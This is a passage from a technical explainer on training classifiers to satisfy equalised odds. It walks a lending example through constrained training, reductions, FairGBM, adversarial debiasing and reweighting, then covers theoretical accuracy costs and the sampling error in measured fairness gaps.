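| Perfect prediction | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 0 |

The original model passes the four-fifths rule even though its error rates are unequal, while a perfect predictor fails it. A developer who requires one group's TPR to be at least 80% of another's is using the rule's threshold but applying it to true positive rates instead of selection rates. The original model would pass that test (a ratio of 0.875) but would fail it if it were applied to false positive rates (0.67).

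## Building the constraint into training

A correction to a finished model can use only the information in that model's output, which in Woodworth and colleagues' savings example was not enough to beat chance. A lender that builds the constraint into training, an approach called in-processing, can get a model that relies on different features. This requires access to the training pipeline, which companies often lack according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or supplies only predictions. The lender also needs to know the group of each applicant in the training data, but usually not the group of a new applicant.

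### Putting a price on violations

Constrained training looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose gaps stay within the slack r:

minimise the error rate, subject to TPR gap ≤ r and FPR gap ≤ r

Most methods turn the two limits into prices. They use the Lagrangian, which adds a charge for each gap to the error rate:

L = error rate + λ₁ × (TPR gap − r) + λ₀ × (FPR gap − r)

λ₁ and λ₀ are Lagrange multipliers. Each sets how much extra error one unit of violation counts as. A multiplier rises while its gap exceeds the limit and falls, to zero if necessary, while the gap is below the limit.

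When the lender in the running example corrects its original model's decisions, each 0.01 of slack lets it correctly classify 6 more of Group 1's repayers and 4 more of its defaulters. Among 2,000 applicants, this lowers the error rate by 0.003 and 0.002 respectively. Dividing each reduction by 0.01 gives the correct penalty weights, 0.3 for the TPR gap and 0.2 for the FPR gap. The two reductions add up to the half percentage point of accuracy that the lender gained from each 0.01 of slack.

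### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reduce the problem to one that ordinary training software can handle, which is fitting a classifier when some mistakes cost more than others. They write equalised odds as linear inequalities. For each group,

group's TPR − overall TPR ≤ c

overall TPR − group's TPR ≤ c

and likewise for the FPR. Two groups give eight inequalities, each with its own price. Since c limits the distance from the overall rate, two groups can differ from each other by up to 2c.

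The algorithm is a game between a player that sets prices and a player that trains classifiers. Each round has four steps.

1. The price player divides a budget of at most B among the eight constraints. It keeps a running total of each constraint's past violations, and the price grows exponentially with that total, so the most violated constraint gets the highest price.
2. The training player converts the prices into a weight for each training example and fits the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes.
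3. The price player measures the new classifier's violations, multiplies them by a learning rate η and adds them to the running totals.
4. The algorithm averages all the classifiers so far. It stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by choosing differently.

To calculate the weights, let λ(a,y) be the price on group a's rate being too high minus the price on its being too low, among people with label y. Let p(a,y) be the share of all training examples that are in group a and have label y, and p(y) the share with label y in any group. Approving such a person then costs an extra

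δ = λ(a,y) / p(a,y) − [λ(1,y) + λ(2,y)] / p(y)

A mistake has weight 1 − δ for a repayer and 1 + δ for a defaulter. If a weight is negative, the algorithm flips the example's label and makes the weight positive.

### Three rounds with the lending example

Suppose the lender can choose between its original model and one based on the cash flow in applicants' bank accounts. The cash-flow model has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in Group 1, and 0.75 and 0.25 in Group 2. It classifies 72.5% of applicants correctly, compared with 75% for the original. Neither model uses the applicant's group. For simplicity, assume the training data match the numbers in the lending example, and set c = 0, B = 1 and η = 10.

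| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a Group 1 repayer | 1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Weight of a Group 1 defaulter | 1 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Weight of a Group 2 repayer | 1 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| Weight of a Group 2 defaulter | 1 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| Weighted mistakes, original model | 500 | 543 | 523 |
| Weighted mistakes, cash-flow model | 550 | 528 | 539 |
| Model chosen | Original | Cash-flow | Original |
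| Violation of the average so far | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

In round 1 all the multipliers are equal, so the penalties for "too high" and "too low" cancel and every mistake counts the same. The algorithm therefore selects the original model. Its largest violations are in Group 2's TPR and Group 1's FPR, each 0.06 below the overall rate, so the multipliers on those two constraints rise most.

By round 2, the net Lagrange multiplier is −0.126 for Group 2's TPR and 0.082 for Group 1's. For a Group 2 repayer, δ is −0.126/0.2 − (0.082 − 0.126)/0.5, or about −0.54, which gives a weight of 1.54. Mistakes about Group 2 now count two to three times as much as mistakes about Group 1, so the learner selects the cash-flow model. That model's gaps have the opposite sign, which shrinks the multipliers, and in round 3 the learner returns to the original model.

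If the algorithm keeps running, it ends up choosing the cash-flow model twice as often as the original model. The lender would then pick a model at random for each applicant, using the cash-flow model with probability two thirds and the original with probability one third. Both groups would have a TPR of 0.733 and an FPR of 0.267, and accuracy would be 73.3%. Correcting the decisions of either model alone would give only 70%.

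### Guarantees and random classifiers

The final classifier chooses between the two models at random because neither meets the constraint alone. Randomising also guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, because a mixture's error rate and fairness gaps are weighted averages of those of its members, which makes the problem linear in the mixing probabilities.

For equalised odds, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops within

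16 × B² × log(4 × number of groups + 1) / ν²

rounds. The mixture's error rate is then within 2ν of the best that any mixture can achieve within the limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Both bounds have an added term for sampling error, which for the limits depends on how many people each group has with each label. With two groups, B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the excess is at most about 0.05, but the bound on the number of rounds is 140 million. Users stop far sooner. One later comparison allowed ten rounds per run.

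The proof assumes that the training player always finds the best classifier for the weighted data. Real training software usually minimises a smooth loss instead and may not find it. The worst-case hardness that Woodworth and colleagues proved remains, because the algorithm relies on the training software to solve the hard part of the problem.

A lender that wants a single, non-random classifier can try a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and keep the model with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For equalised odds, the grid has two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. Even with two groups, the grid search sometimes missed the smallest violations on the training data. They don't resolve what to do when the training data don't record group membership, as is the case for many American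 lenders.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

A simpler approach fixes the prices in advance and trains once. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) describes an equalised odds penalty based on average scores. With a separate weight for each label, the training objective is

loss + α₁ × |difference in average score among repayers| + α₀ × |difference in average score among defaulters|

Adding a penalty for differences in average scores between groups needs only a small change to existing code, and the trained model need not use the applicant's group as an input. But a small gap in average scores does not guarantee a small gap in error rates.

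The weights also do not correspond to any known slack. Suppose the lender corrects its original model with penalties on the actual gaps, at weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The original decisions have a penalised loss of 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.30. A slack of 0.05 gives 0.275 + 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.30, and exact equality also gives 0.30. With slightly lower weights the lender would keep the original model, and with slightly higher ones it would equalise the rates completely. No fixed pair of weights singles out a slack of 0.05. Training a full score usually gives a more gradual trade-off, but the lender still has to find the right weights by trial.

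*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. It notes that a penalty weight that works for one model or task may fail for another, and that multiple weights have to be tuned jointly. A penalty for equalised odds has at least two weights. With a constraint, the developer sets the allowed gap directly.

### Separate losses for the two players

Retraining a neural network from scratch in every round takes a lot of computation. Updating the model and the Lagrange multipliers together in small steps takes less, but error rates have no useful gradient. A neural network's loss is also not convex, so the game may have no equilibrium between a single model and a single set of multipliers. The updates can then oscillate between different models without converging.

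*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the two players different losses. The player that trains the model uses the gradient of a smooth surrogate, while the player that sets the penalty weight uses the actual error rates. If the surrogate shows no gap but the actual TPRs differ, the penalty weight keeps rising and training keeps raising the disadvantaged group's scores. If both players used the surrogate, the weight would stop rising too early. The method still needs a surrogate that roughly tracks the error rates.

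Cotter and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal mixture of models that nearly meets the actual constraints. They also show how to shrink the mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints, or nine for the eight inequalities above. The proof again assumes a perfect optimiser, but in practice they use ordinary gradient steps. Another version of the algorithm produces a single model, without a guarantee.

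*AL-CoLe* (2025) addresses the instability with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation. In its fairness experiment, this damped the oscillation of the Lagrange multipliers, and the final model was about as good as a random mixture of the models produced during standard Lagrangian training. Such a mixture is impractical for neural networks because the lender would have to store and run many of them. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, report that there is still no standard method for constrained training of deep networks.

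### Constrained gradient boosting

Lenders often use gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, apply the two-loss idea to it. For a person with score f, where positive scores mean a positive prediction, the surrogates are

false positive: log(1 + eᶠ)

false negative: log(1 + e⁻ᶠ)

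Each new tree reduces the ordinary loss plus the surrogate gaps, each weighted by a multiplier. The algorithm then raises or lowers the multipliers according to the actual error rates. A random mixture needs no extra storage here, since each earlier version of the model consists of the first trees of the final one. Using the final model alone usually gives similar results but loses the guarantee.

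Cruz and colleagues compared running times on census data covering 1.6 million people, allowing each method 100 trained models. Ordinary boosting took 4.6 hours, FairGBM took 9.9 and the reductions method took 99.4. The reductions method also returns only yes-or-no decisions, so they could not use it to detect fraudulent bank account applications, where the bank needed a threshold that wrongly blocked at most 5% of honest customers.

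They equalised the false negative rates of men and women on the census data, and the false positive rates of different age groups on the fraud data. The method accepts constraints on both rates at once, as equalised odds requires, but neither experiment shows how well it would meet both constraints.

### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a model for equalised odds by pairing it with a second model, the adversary. The adversary learns to predict the group from the main model's prediction and the true label. The main model learns to predict the label while making the adversary less accurate. If the adversary received only the prediction, the method would enforce demographic parity instead.

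Let g be the slope of the main model's loss and h the slope of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. At each step the main model moves against

g − (projection of g onto h) − α × h

The projection removes any part of the prediction-improving step that would also lower or raise the adversary's loss. The last term then increases that loss, and α controls how strongly.

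The main model satisfies equalised odds if even the best possible adversary cannot predict the protected attribute better from the model's output and the label than from the label alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that training produces such a model if both models converge and the adversary's loss function has a suitable shape. They acknowledge that the loss seldom has this shape when the models are neural networks.

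"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" tested its method by predicting high incomes from census data. The gap between men and women fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points for the false positive rate and from 8.3 to 1.1 points for the false negative rate, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The remaining gaps were not statistically significant, but the test data included only 590 high-earning women, so a gap of about four points in the false negative rate could have gone undetected.

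Zhang and colleagues' first models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. To reach equalised odds, they had to increase α gradually while shrinking the step size. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make training diverge.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) applies the adversary to a model's internal summary of the features instead of its predictions. It proves that the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps of any classifier built on that summary cannot exceed the success of the best possible adversary, given the label. This would suit a company that shares data with others who will train their own models. But an actual adversary may be weaker than the best one, so the gaps may be large even if it fails to guess the group.

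### Reweighting the data beforehand

The method that needs the least extra computation gives each training example a fixed weight and then trains as usual. Yu and colleagues calculate the weight by dividing the size of the person's group by the number of people in it with the same label. In the lending example, repayers in Group 1 and defaulters in Group 2 get a weight of 1,000/600 = 1.67, and everyone else gets 1,000/400 = 2.5, so repayers and defaulters have equal total weight within each group. An older scheme by Kamiran and Calders also multiplies by the number of people with that label overall, which makes no difference here because there are as many repayers as defaulters. On census data, the weighting raised the training time only from 1.18 to 1.23 seconds. However, it guarantees only that the average odds difference is zero when calculated from scores on the training data. The original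 lending model's decisions already have an average odds difference of zero. In Yu and colleagues' test on credit card defaults, the score-based measure was zero on the training data, but the actual TPRs still differed by up to 0.17 between groups. Their model also takes the group as an input, so the lender would need to know each new applicant's group.

### Several classes and several criteria

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the reductions method to labels with more than two classes. Each example gets a weight for every class instead of a single weight. The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes. For two groups and three loan outcomes (paid on time, paid late and defaulted), equalised odds written this way has 36 inequalities, compared with eight for two outcomes.

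The extension can also enforce equalised odds and demographic parity together. The two conflict when base rates differ, so a useful result depends on how much slack the constraints allow. The gap between the mixture and the best solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, again assuming that the training step is nearly optimal.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested all three versions on seven multi-class data sets and three two-class ones. In the two-class tests, enforcing both criteria reduced every gap measured, though usually by less than a version aimed at that gap alone. Predictive performance fell somewhat on two of the data sets with the most classes, where results were most sensitive to a very tight tolerance. One weakness of the evaluation is that its measure of equalised odds averages signed TPR and FPR differences, which can cancel out.

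### Changing the trade-off after training

With most of these methods, a lender that wants a different slack has to retrain the model. Several recent methods avoid this. One of them, YOTO, trains a single neural network that takes the trade-off setting as an extra input, so the lender can change the setting after training. The network usually has to be about twice as wide as one trained for a single setting, so each prediction takes more computation.

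*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* prepares a model during training for group-specific thresholds that the lender sets later. For example, demographic parity might require a threshold of 30% for Group 2 when accuracy alone would call for 50%. Refusing an applicant with a 32% chance of repaying instead of approving them avoids 0.36 mistakes on average (0.68 − 0.32), but refusing one with a 48% chance avoids only 0.04. As the lender relaxes the constraint, the threshold rises from 30%, first excluding the approved applicants who are least likely to repay. The method therefore transforms the features so that scores between the two thresholds cluster near 30%, which lets a small relaxation recover a lot of accuracy.

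Changing the slack afterwards takes only a quick search for new thresholds. But the lender must know each applicant's group, which raises legal problems. The experiments, which include YOTO as a comparison, constrain and measure only demographic parity. One threshold per group is generally not enough for equalised odds, which the paper leaves for future work.

*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) presents a method that works on the outputs of trained models and controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy with one weight. It reports both equalised odds and demographic parity gaps on three data sets with two classes. The weight's effect was less regular with neural networks, and a stronger setting sometimes changed both fairness and accuracy sharply.

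### Tests on equalised odds and on demographic parity

A method that achieves demographic parity may leave gaps in error rates unchanged or widen them. When Boubekraoui and colleagues trained for demographic parity alone on census data, the error-rate gaps between men and women grew. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested logistic regression models on inputs that an attacker had altered. As the limit on the acceptance-rate gap tightened, the models' average TPR gap went from 9.8 points in one direction to 19.9 points in the other.

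The table shows which criteria the training methods enforced in their tests, and whether the lender needs a new applicant's group.

| Method | Criterion enforced in tests | Group needed for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions (Agarwal and colleagues) | Equalised odds; demographic parity | No |
| Generalised reductions (Boubekraoui and colleagues) | Equalised odds; demographic parity; both together | No |
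| Constrained boosting (Cruz and colleagues) | Equal TPR or equal FPR, never both | No |
| Adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | Equalised odds on census data | No |
| Reweighting (Yu and colleagues) | Equalised odds, through the average odds difference | Yes, in their model |
| Penalty (*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*) | Demographic parity | Not in principle |
| Thresholds set after training (*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*) | Demographic parity | Yes |

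Software documentation often leaves such details out. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits. For five of the methods, including AIF360's versions of reweighting and grid search, they could not find out whether the method guarantees fairness.

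## How much accuracy must be lost in principle

Part of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint may come from a poor training method or too little data. To isolate the loss that no method can avoid, we assume the lender knows the true distribution of features, groups and outcomes, and that all labels are correct. The lender then chooses the most accurate of all classifiers whose violation is within the slack r.

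Under these assumptions, a constraint can never raise accuracy. Every classifier that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit only removes options. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, make this argument for acceptance rates and true positive rates, and it also holds for equalised odds. No accuracy is lost when the most accurate classifier already meets the limit. This is true of a perfect predictor, and of the best imperfect one if the groups have the same ROC curve and base rate.

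Otherwise, the loss of accuracy depends on which decisions the constraint changes. Menon and Williamson show that the loss is the sum of the extra mistakes expected from each changed decision, so little accuracy is lost if the constraint changes decisions only about people whose chance of the outcome being predicted is close to 50%.

### Different ROC curves and different base rates

In the running lending example, accuracy drops from 75% to 70% because the two groups have different ROC curves. If the model worked as well for Group 2 as for Group 1, the constraint would not reduce accuracy.

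When base rates differ, equalised odds can reduce accuracy even if the groups share one ROC curve. Suppose a lender has 1,000 older applicants, of whom 75% would repay, and 1,000 younger applicants, of whom 25% would. A score sorts them into four bands. Band A contains 60% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters in each age group. Each of the other bands also contains the same share of repayers in both age groups, and the same share of defaulters.

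| Band | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 475, of whom 95% repay | 225, of whom 67% repay |
| B | 20% | 10% | 175, of whom 86% repay | 125, of whom 40% repay |
| C | 10% | 20% | 125, of whom 60% repay | 175, of whom 14% repay |
| D | 10% | 60% | 225, of whom 33% repay | 475, of whom 5% repay |

The same band corresponds to a different chance of repaying in each group because the groups have different base rates. The most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, so it approves bands A to C for older applicants but only band A for younger ones. However, equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the ROC curve.

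| Bands approved | FPR | TPR | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, younger | Accuracy if used for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A, B and C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75% |

Without the constraint, the lender's decisions are correct for 82.5% of each group. With it, the best choice is to approve bands A and B in both groups, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The lender has to refuse 125 older applicants with a 60% chance of repaying and approve 125 younger ones with a 40% chance. Each change adds 25 mistakes, so the lender makes 50 more mistakes among 2,000 people, and accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points.

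Equal opportunity reduces accuracy as much as equalised odds does here, because two groups on the same ROC curve with the same TPR also have the same FPR, unless the lender approves more defaulters in one group than it needs to.

If the difference in base rates were smaller, the constraint might not reduce accuracy at all. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the most accurate rule would already approve bands A and B in both groups. This depends on the score having only four bands. On a smooth curve, any difference in base rates moves the two groups' best points apart, though only slightly if the difference is small.

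The lender also gains exactly 2.5 points from knowing applicants' ages. If it saw only the bands, it would approve everyone in A and B, because 67% of all applicants in band B repay and only 33% of those in band C do. It would be right 80% of the time and would satisfy equalised odds without being constrained to. The extra 2.5 points come from using group membership as a proxy for the outcome, which equalised odds rules out, so the lender loses them when it meets the criterion.

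### The most accurate classifier under the constraint

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give an explicit formula for the group thresholds that are most accurate under equal opportunity. Let q be the share of the whole population who are repayers in a given group, and let λ₁ be the price on the TPR gap, as in the Lagrangian used for training. The thresholds are

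group with the higher TPR: q / (2q − λ₁)

group with the lower TPR: q / (2q + λ₁)

When λ₁ = 0, both thresholds are 50%. As λ₁ increases, the threshold rises for the group with the higher TPR and falls for the other group. In the age example, q is 0.375 for older applicants and 0.125 for younger ones, so λ₁ = 0.25 gives thresholds of 75% and 25% respectively. At these thresholds, applicants in bands A and B are approved in both groups.

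Equalised odds adds a price λ₀ on the FPR gap. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the population who are repayers and defaulters in the group, and η the applicant's chance of repaying. In the group with the higher rates, the lender approves an applicant when

2η − 1 > λ₁ × η/q₁ + λ₀ × (1 − η)/q₀

The left-hand side is the average gain in correct decisions from approving the applicant, and the right-hand side is the penalty for widening the two gaps. In the other group, approving an applicant narrows the gaps, so the right-hand side is negative. Solving for η again gives one threshold per group. In the age example, a penalty weight of 0.125 on each gap gives the same thresholds of 75% and 25%.

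One threshold per group is not always enough for equalised odds with positive slack, although Zeng and colleagues state that it is for any positive slack if the probabilities are smoothly distributed. Suppose Group 2's best point has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30, while Group 1's curve passes through a TPR of 0.95 at an FPR of 0.25. With a slack of 0.05, Group 1 must have a TPR of at most 0.75 and an FPR of at least 0.25, and no single threshold gives both. The lender has to mix thresholds at random, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues.

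Menon and Williamson show that when a lender may not use group membership, the optimal threshold varies from person to person, depending on how strongly the other features suggest membership of one group. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying can get different decisions because one looks more like a typical member of the group with the higher TPR. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the theory to several sensitive attributes and also finds thresholds that vary between individuals.

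As slack grows, each equal increase recovers the same amount of accuracy or less, as it does when a lender corrects a finished model. Menon and Williamson prove this for constraints on a single gap, as do Zeng and colleagues. In the age example, the unconstrained TPR gap is 0.30. Under equal opportunity, the lender first approves younger applicants in band B, which closes 0.20 of the gap and lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Closing the last 0.10 means refusing older applicants in band C, which lowers accuracy by another 1.25 points.

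Under equalised odds, accuracy in this example falls at a constant rate, by about 0.08 points for each 0.01 of slack removed. Approving band B mostly closes the TPR gap and refusing band C mostly closes the FPR gap, so the lender has to do both together.

### When no fair classifier beats a constant one

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* that, in some populations, no classifier satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. The result covers every possible classifier, including randomised ones and those that use group membership. The table shows one of their examples using 800 loan applicants.

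| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters without a steady job | 300 | 45% | 135 |
| Renters with a steady job | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Homeowners without a steady job | 200 | 75% | 150 |
| Homeowners with a steady job | 200 | 80% | 160 |

The most accurate rule refuses only the renters without a steady job and is right 68.75% of the time. But it approves 75 of the 210 renters who would repay and all 310 of the homeowners who would. To equalise the TPRs, the lender would have to refuse homeowners too, all of whom are likely to repay. For every creditworthy renter it refuses, it must refuse about 1.5 creditworthy homeowners, and refusing the homeowners loses more than four times as much accuracy as refusing the renters gains. The most accurate fair rule is therefore to approve everybody, which is right 65% of the time.

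If the TPRs for renters and homeowners are allowed to differ by up to 0.05, the lender can refuse a few renters without refusing any homeowners, but its accuracy rises only to 65.3%.

This can happen only when the features leave the outcome uncertain, since a perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity. It also requires at least one group in which nobody's chance of repaying is above 50% or nobody's is below it, because Pinzón and colleagues prove that a fair classifier can be more accurate than every constant one when both groups contain people above and below 50%. For example, if approving everyone is the best constant rule, the lender can refuse a few applicants with chances below 50% in each group, choosing the numbers so that both TPRs fall equally. Accuracy then rises in both groups.

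Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the impossibility also applies to it. Having people on each side of 50% in both groups does not give the same reassurance under equalised odds, because the lender must also match the false positive rates. If a small group has a low base rate and nearly uninformative features, equalised odds can still leave only a constant rule.

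Pinzón and colleagues had to alter real census income data to produce a case where predicting a low income for everyone was the most accurate rule under equal opportunity. They kept six columns, reduced each to two values and randomly lowered the rate of high incomes by 30% for both sexes. Such a case is more likely to arise with crude features and a rare outcome than with a detailed credit file.

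### Bounds that apply to any classifier

Calculating the exact optimum requires everyone's true probability, which nobody has. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, instead derive an upper limit on accuracy from a few summary figures. For two groups and overall base rate α, each group gives a limit of

max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) × D + r × (the other group's share of the population)

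and the lower of the two applies. D is the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any classifier can achieve in the group. Statisticians call it the total variation distance between the features of repayers and defaulters. With no slack, the group that is hardest to classify limits everyone. Each unit of slack lets the other group do better in proportion to its size.

In the running lending example, if the original model's decisions are the only information besides the group, D is 0.4 for Group 2 and the limit is 0.70 + 0.5r. This equals the best accuracy the lender can achieve for any slack up to 0.10. In the age example, D is 0.6 in both groups, so the limit at zero slack is 80%, which is also exact. The limit then rises too quickly, reaching 82.5% at a slack of 0.05, although the lender needs a slack of 0.30 to achieve that accuracy.

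Zhong and Tandon estimated their limits on three data sets, comparing white people with everyone else.

| Upper limit on accuracy | COMPAS | Law School | Adult (census income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Slack of 0.05 | 72.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Exact equalised odds | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |

The drop of more than ten points for COMPAS is a difference between two upper limits, so it neither estimates nor bounds the actual loss. The unconstrained limit is also doubtful. Using small neural networks, Zhong and Tandon estimated D at 0.31 and 0.34 within the two groups but 0.55 for everyone together. Pooling the groups can raise D by no more than the difference in racial mix between reoffenders and other defendants, which is about 0.08 by ProPublica's counts. That would put the pooled figure at 0.41 or less and the unconstrained limit at about 74%.

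They also trained classifiers with three existing fairness penalties and plotted their test accuracy at different levels of slack. They describe the limit as a close approximation to what these classifiers achieved. Other COMPAS results suggest that classifiers fall further below the limit. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) reached about 64% accuracy with fairness gaps near zero, which is five or six points below the limit, although they included only black and white defendants.

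Chai and colleagues got a different result when they estimated the best achievable accuracy for a given type of model on COMPAS, census income data and celebrity photographs. As they reduced the permitted gap between groups, accuracy fell noticeably under demographic parity but barely changed under equalised odds. They conclude that the trade-off between equalised odds and accuracy is not inherent.

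The curve is flat because the calculation behind it does not require each group's rates to lie on or below that group's ROC curve. It looks only for a TPR and an FPR in each group that keep the gaps within the limit, without overall accuracy or either group's accuracy exceeding what ordinary training achieves. In the age example, a TPR of 0.825 and an FPR of 0.175 in both groups would meet these conditions with 82.5% accuracy and no violation, but the real ROC curve reaches a TPR of only 0.75 at that FPR. The table compares the two bounds with the true optimum.

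| Slack | Best accuracy under equalised odds | Limit from Zhong and Tandon | Frontier from Chai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.05 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

A flat upper bound on accuracy does not rule out a real loss. Chai and colleagues' own theory, which assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, predicts that satisfying equalised odds with their training method lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on COMPAS, 2.9 on the photographs and 4.4 on the census data. Some of that loss may be due to the method, so the unavoidable loss lies somewhere between zero, which their flat bound allows, and these figures.

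### Accuracy measured on an ideal distribution

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argue that there need be no trade-off. They suppose that the recorded features capture people's true ability less well for a disadvantaged group, for instance because of unequal opportunities. They prove that for any fair classifier that loses accuracy on the recorded data, there is an ideal distribution on which it satisfies equal opportunity and is as accurate as possible.

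Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay, and that test scores among repayers and among defaulters each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the advantaged group, repayers average 140 and defaulters 100, so the best threshold is 120 and only 2.3% of repayers fall below it. In the disadvantaged group, repayers average 120 and defaulters 100, so the best threshold is 110 and 15.9% of repayers fall below it. Lowering this threshold to 100 reduces that share to 2.3% and satisfies equal opportunity, but half the group's defaulters now get loans.

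Now imagine a better test on which the disadvantaged group's defaulters average 80, while its repayers still average 120.

| Disadvantaged group | Actual test | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate threshold | 110 | 100 |
| Accuracy at that threshold | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy at 100, the fair threshold | 73.9% | 97.7% |

The fair threshold loses ten points of accuracy in this group on the actual test and none on the ideal one. Dutta and colleagues prove that the trade-off exists on the given data whenever one group's repayers and defaulters are harder to tell apart, but they recommend judging accuracy on the ideal distribution instead. Menon and Williamson, Pinzón and colleagues, and Zhong and Tandon all measure accuracy on the distribution the lender faces, so their theorems do not contradict Dutta and colleagues' result.

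The recommendation is harder to accept than the theorem. Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, so the extra defaulters approved at a threshold of 100 really do default, whatever a better test would have shown. The theorem also guarantees a suitable ideal distribution without showing that it describes anyone's true ability. A lender would need separate evidence for that. (If the recorded labels are wrong, enforcing a constraint can raise accuracy against the true ones, which is a different argument.)

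Their main analysis also sets the base rate at one half in every group, so it covers the loss from different ROC curves but not the loss in the age example, where the score is equally informative about both groups. Better features can reduce both losses. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting another feature makes a group's repayers and defaulters easier to separate, which can make the lender more accurate on its real applicants.

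## Training data versus held-out data

A lender never knows the true distribution of features, groups and outcomes, so it has to estimate accuracy and the fairness violation from a sample. It can measure both on the training data and on held-out data, but only the held-out measurements estimate how the model will treat new applicants.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* reports all four for a small neural network that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. The constraint allowed the TPR for each group (black people, white people, women and men) to be at most five points above the overall TPR.

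| | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 64.7% |
| Worst group's excess over the limit | None | 3.8 points |

The training figures still help to identify the cause of a violation. A large violation on the training data means the method failed to enforce the constraint, perhaps because it relied on a poor surrogate. If the violation is small on the training data but large on held-out data, the likely causes are overfitting and small samples. If it becomes large only once the lender uses the model, the applicants may differ from the people in the data.

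Equalised-odds violations can grow far more than error rates between training and test data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on photographs of celebrities and found that the violation changed by more than ten times as much as the error rate. The violation depends on rates within groups, some of which may contain few people, whereas accuracy is averaged over everyone.

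### Sampling error in a measured gap

Even if a model never changes, its measured TPR gap varies from one sample to the next. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ repayers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

measured gap ± 1.96 × √(TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂)/n₂)

The table applies this to the TPRs in the lending example, 0.80 and 0.70, for different numbers of repayers.

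| Repayers in Group 1 | Repayers in Group 2 | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 50 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

With 50 people who repaid in each group, a measured gap of ten percentage points is compatible with no true gap and with a true gap of 27 points. Collecting 100 times as many cases from Group 1 alone barely helps, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 people in Group 2. With two groups, equalised odds compares four rates, one for each combination of group and label, and the smallest combination largely determines how precise the result is. Even a large group may have few people with one of the labels, for example when the label is fraud.

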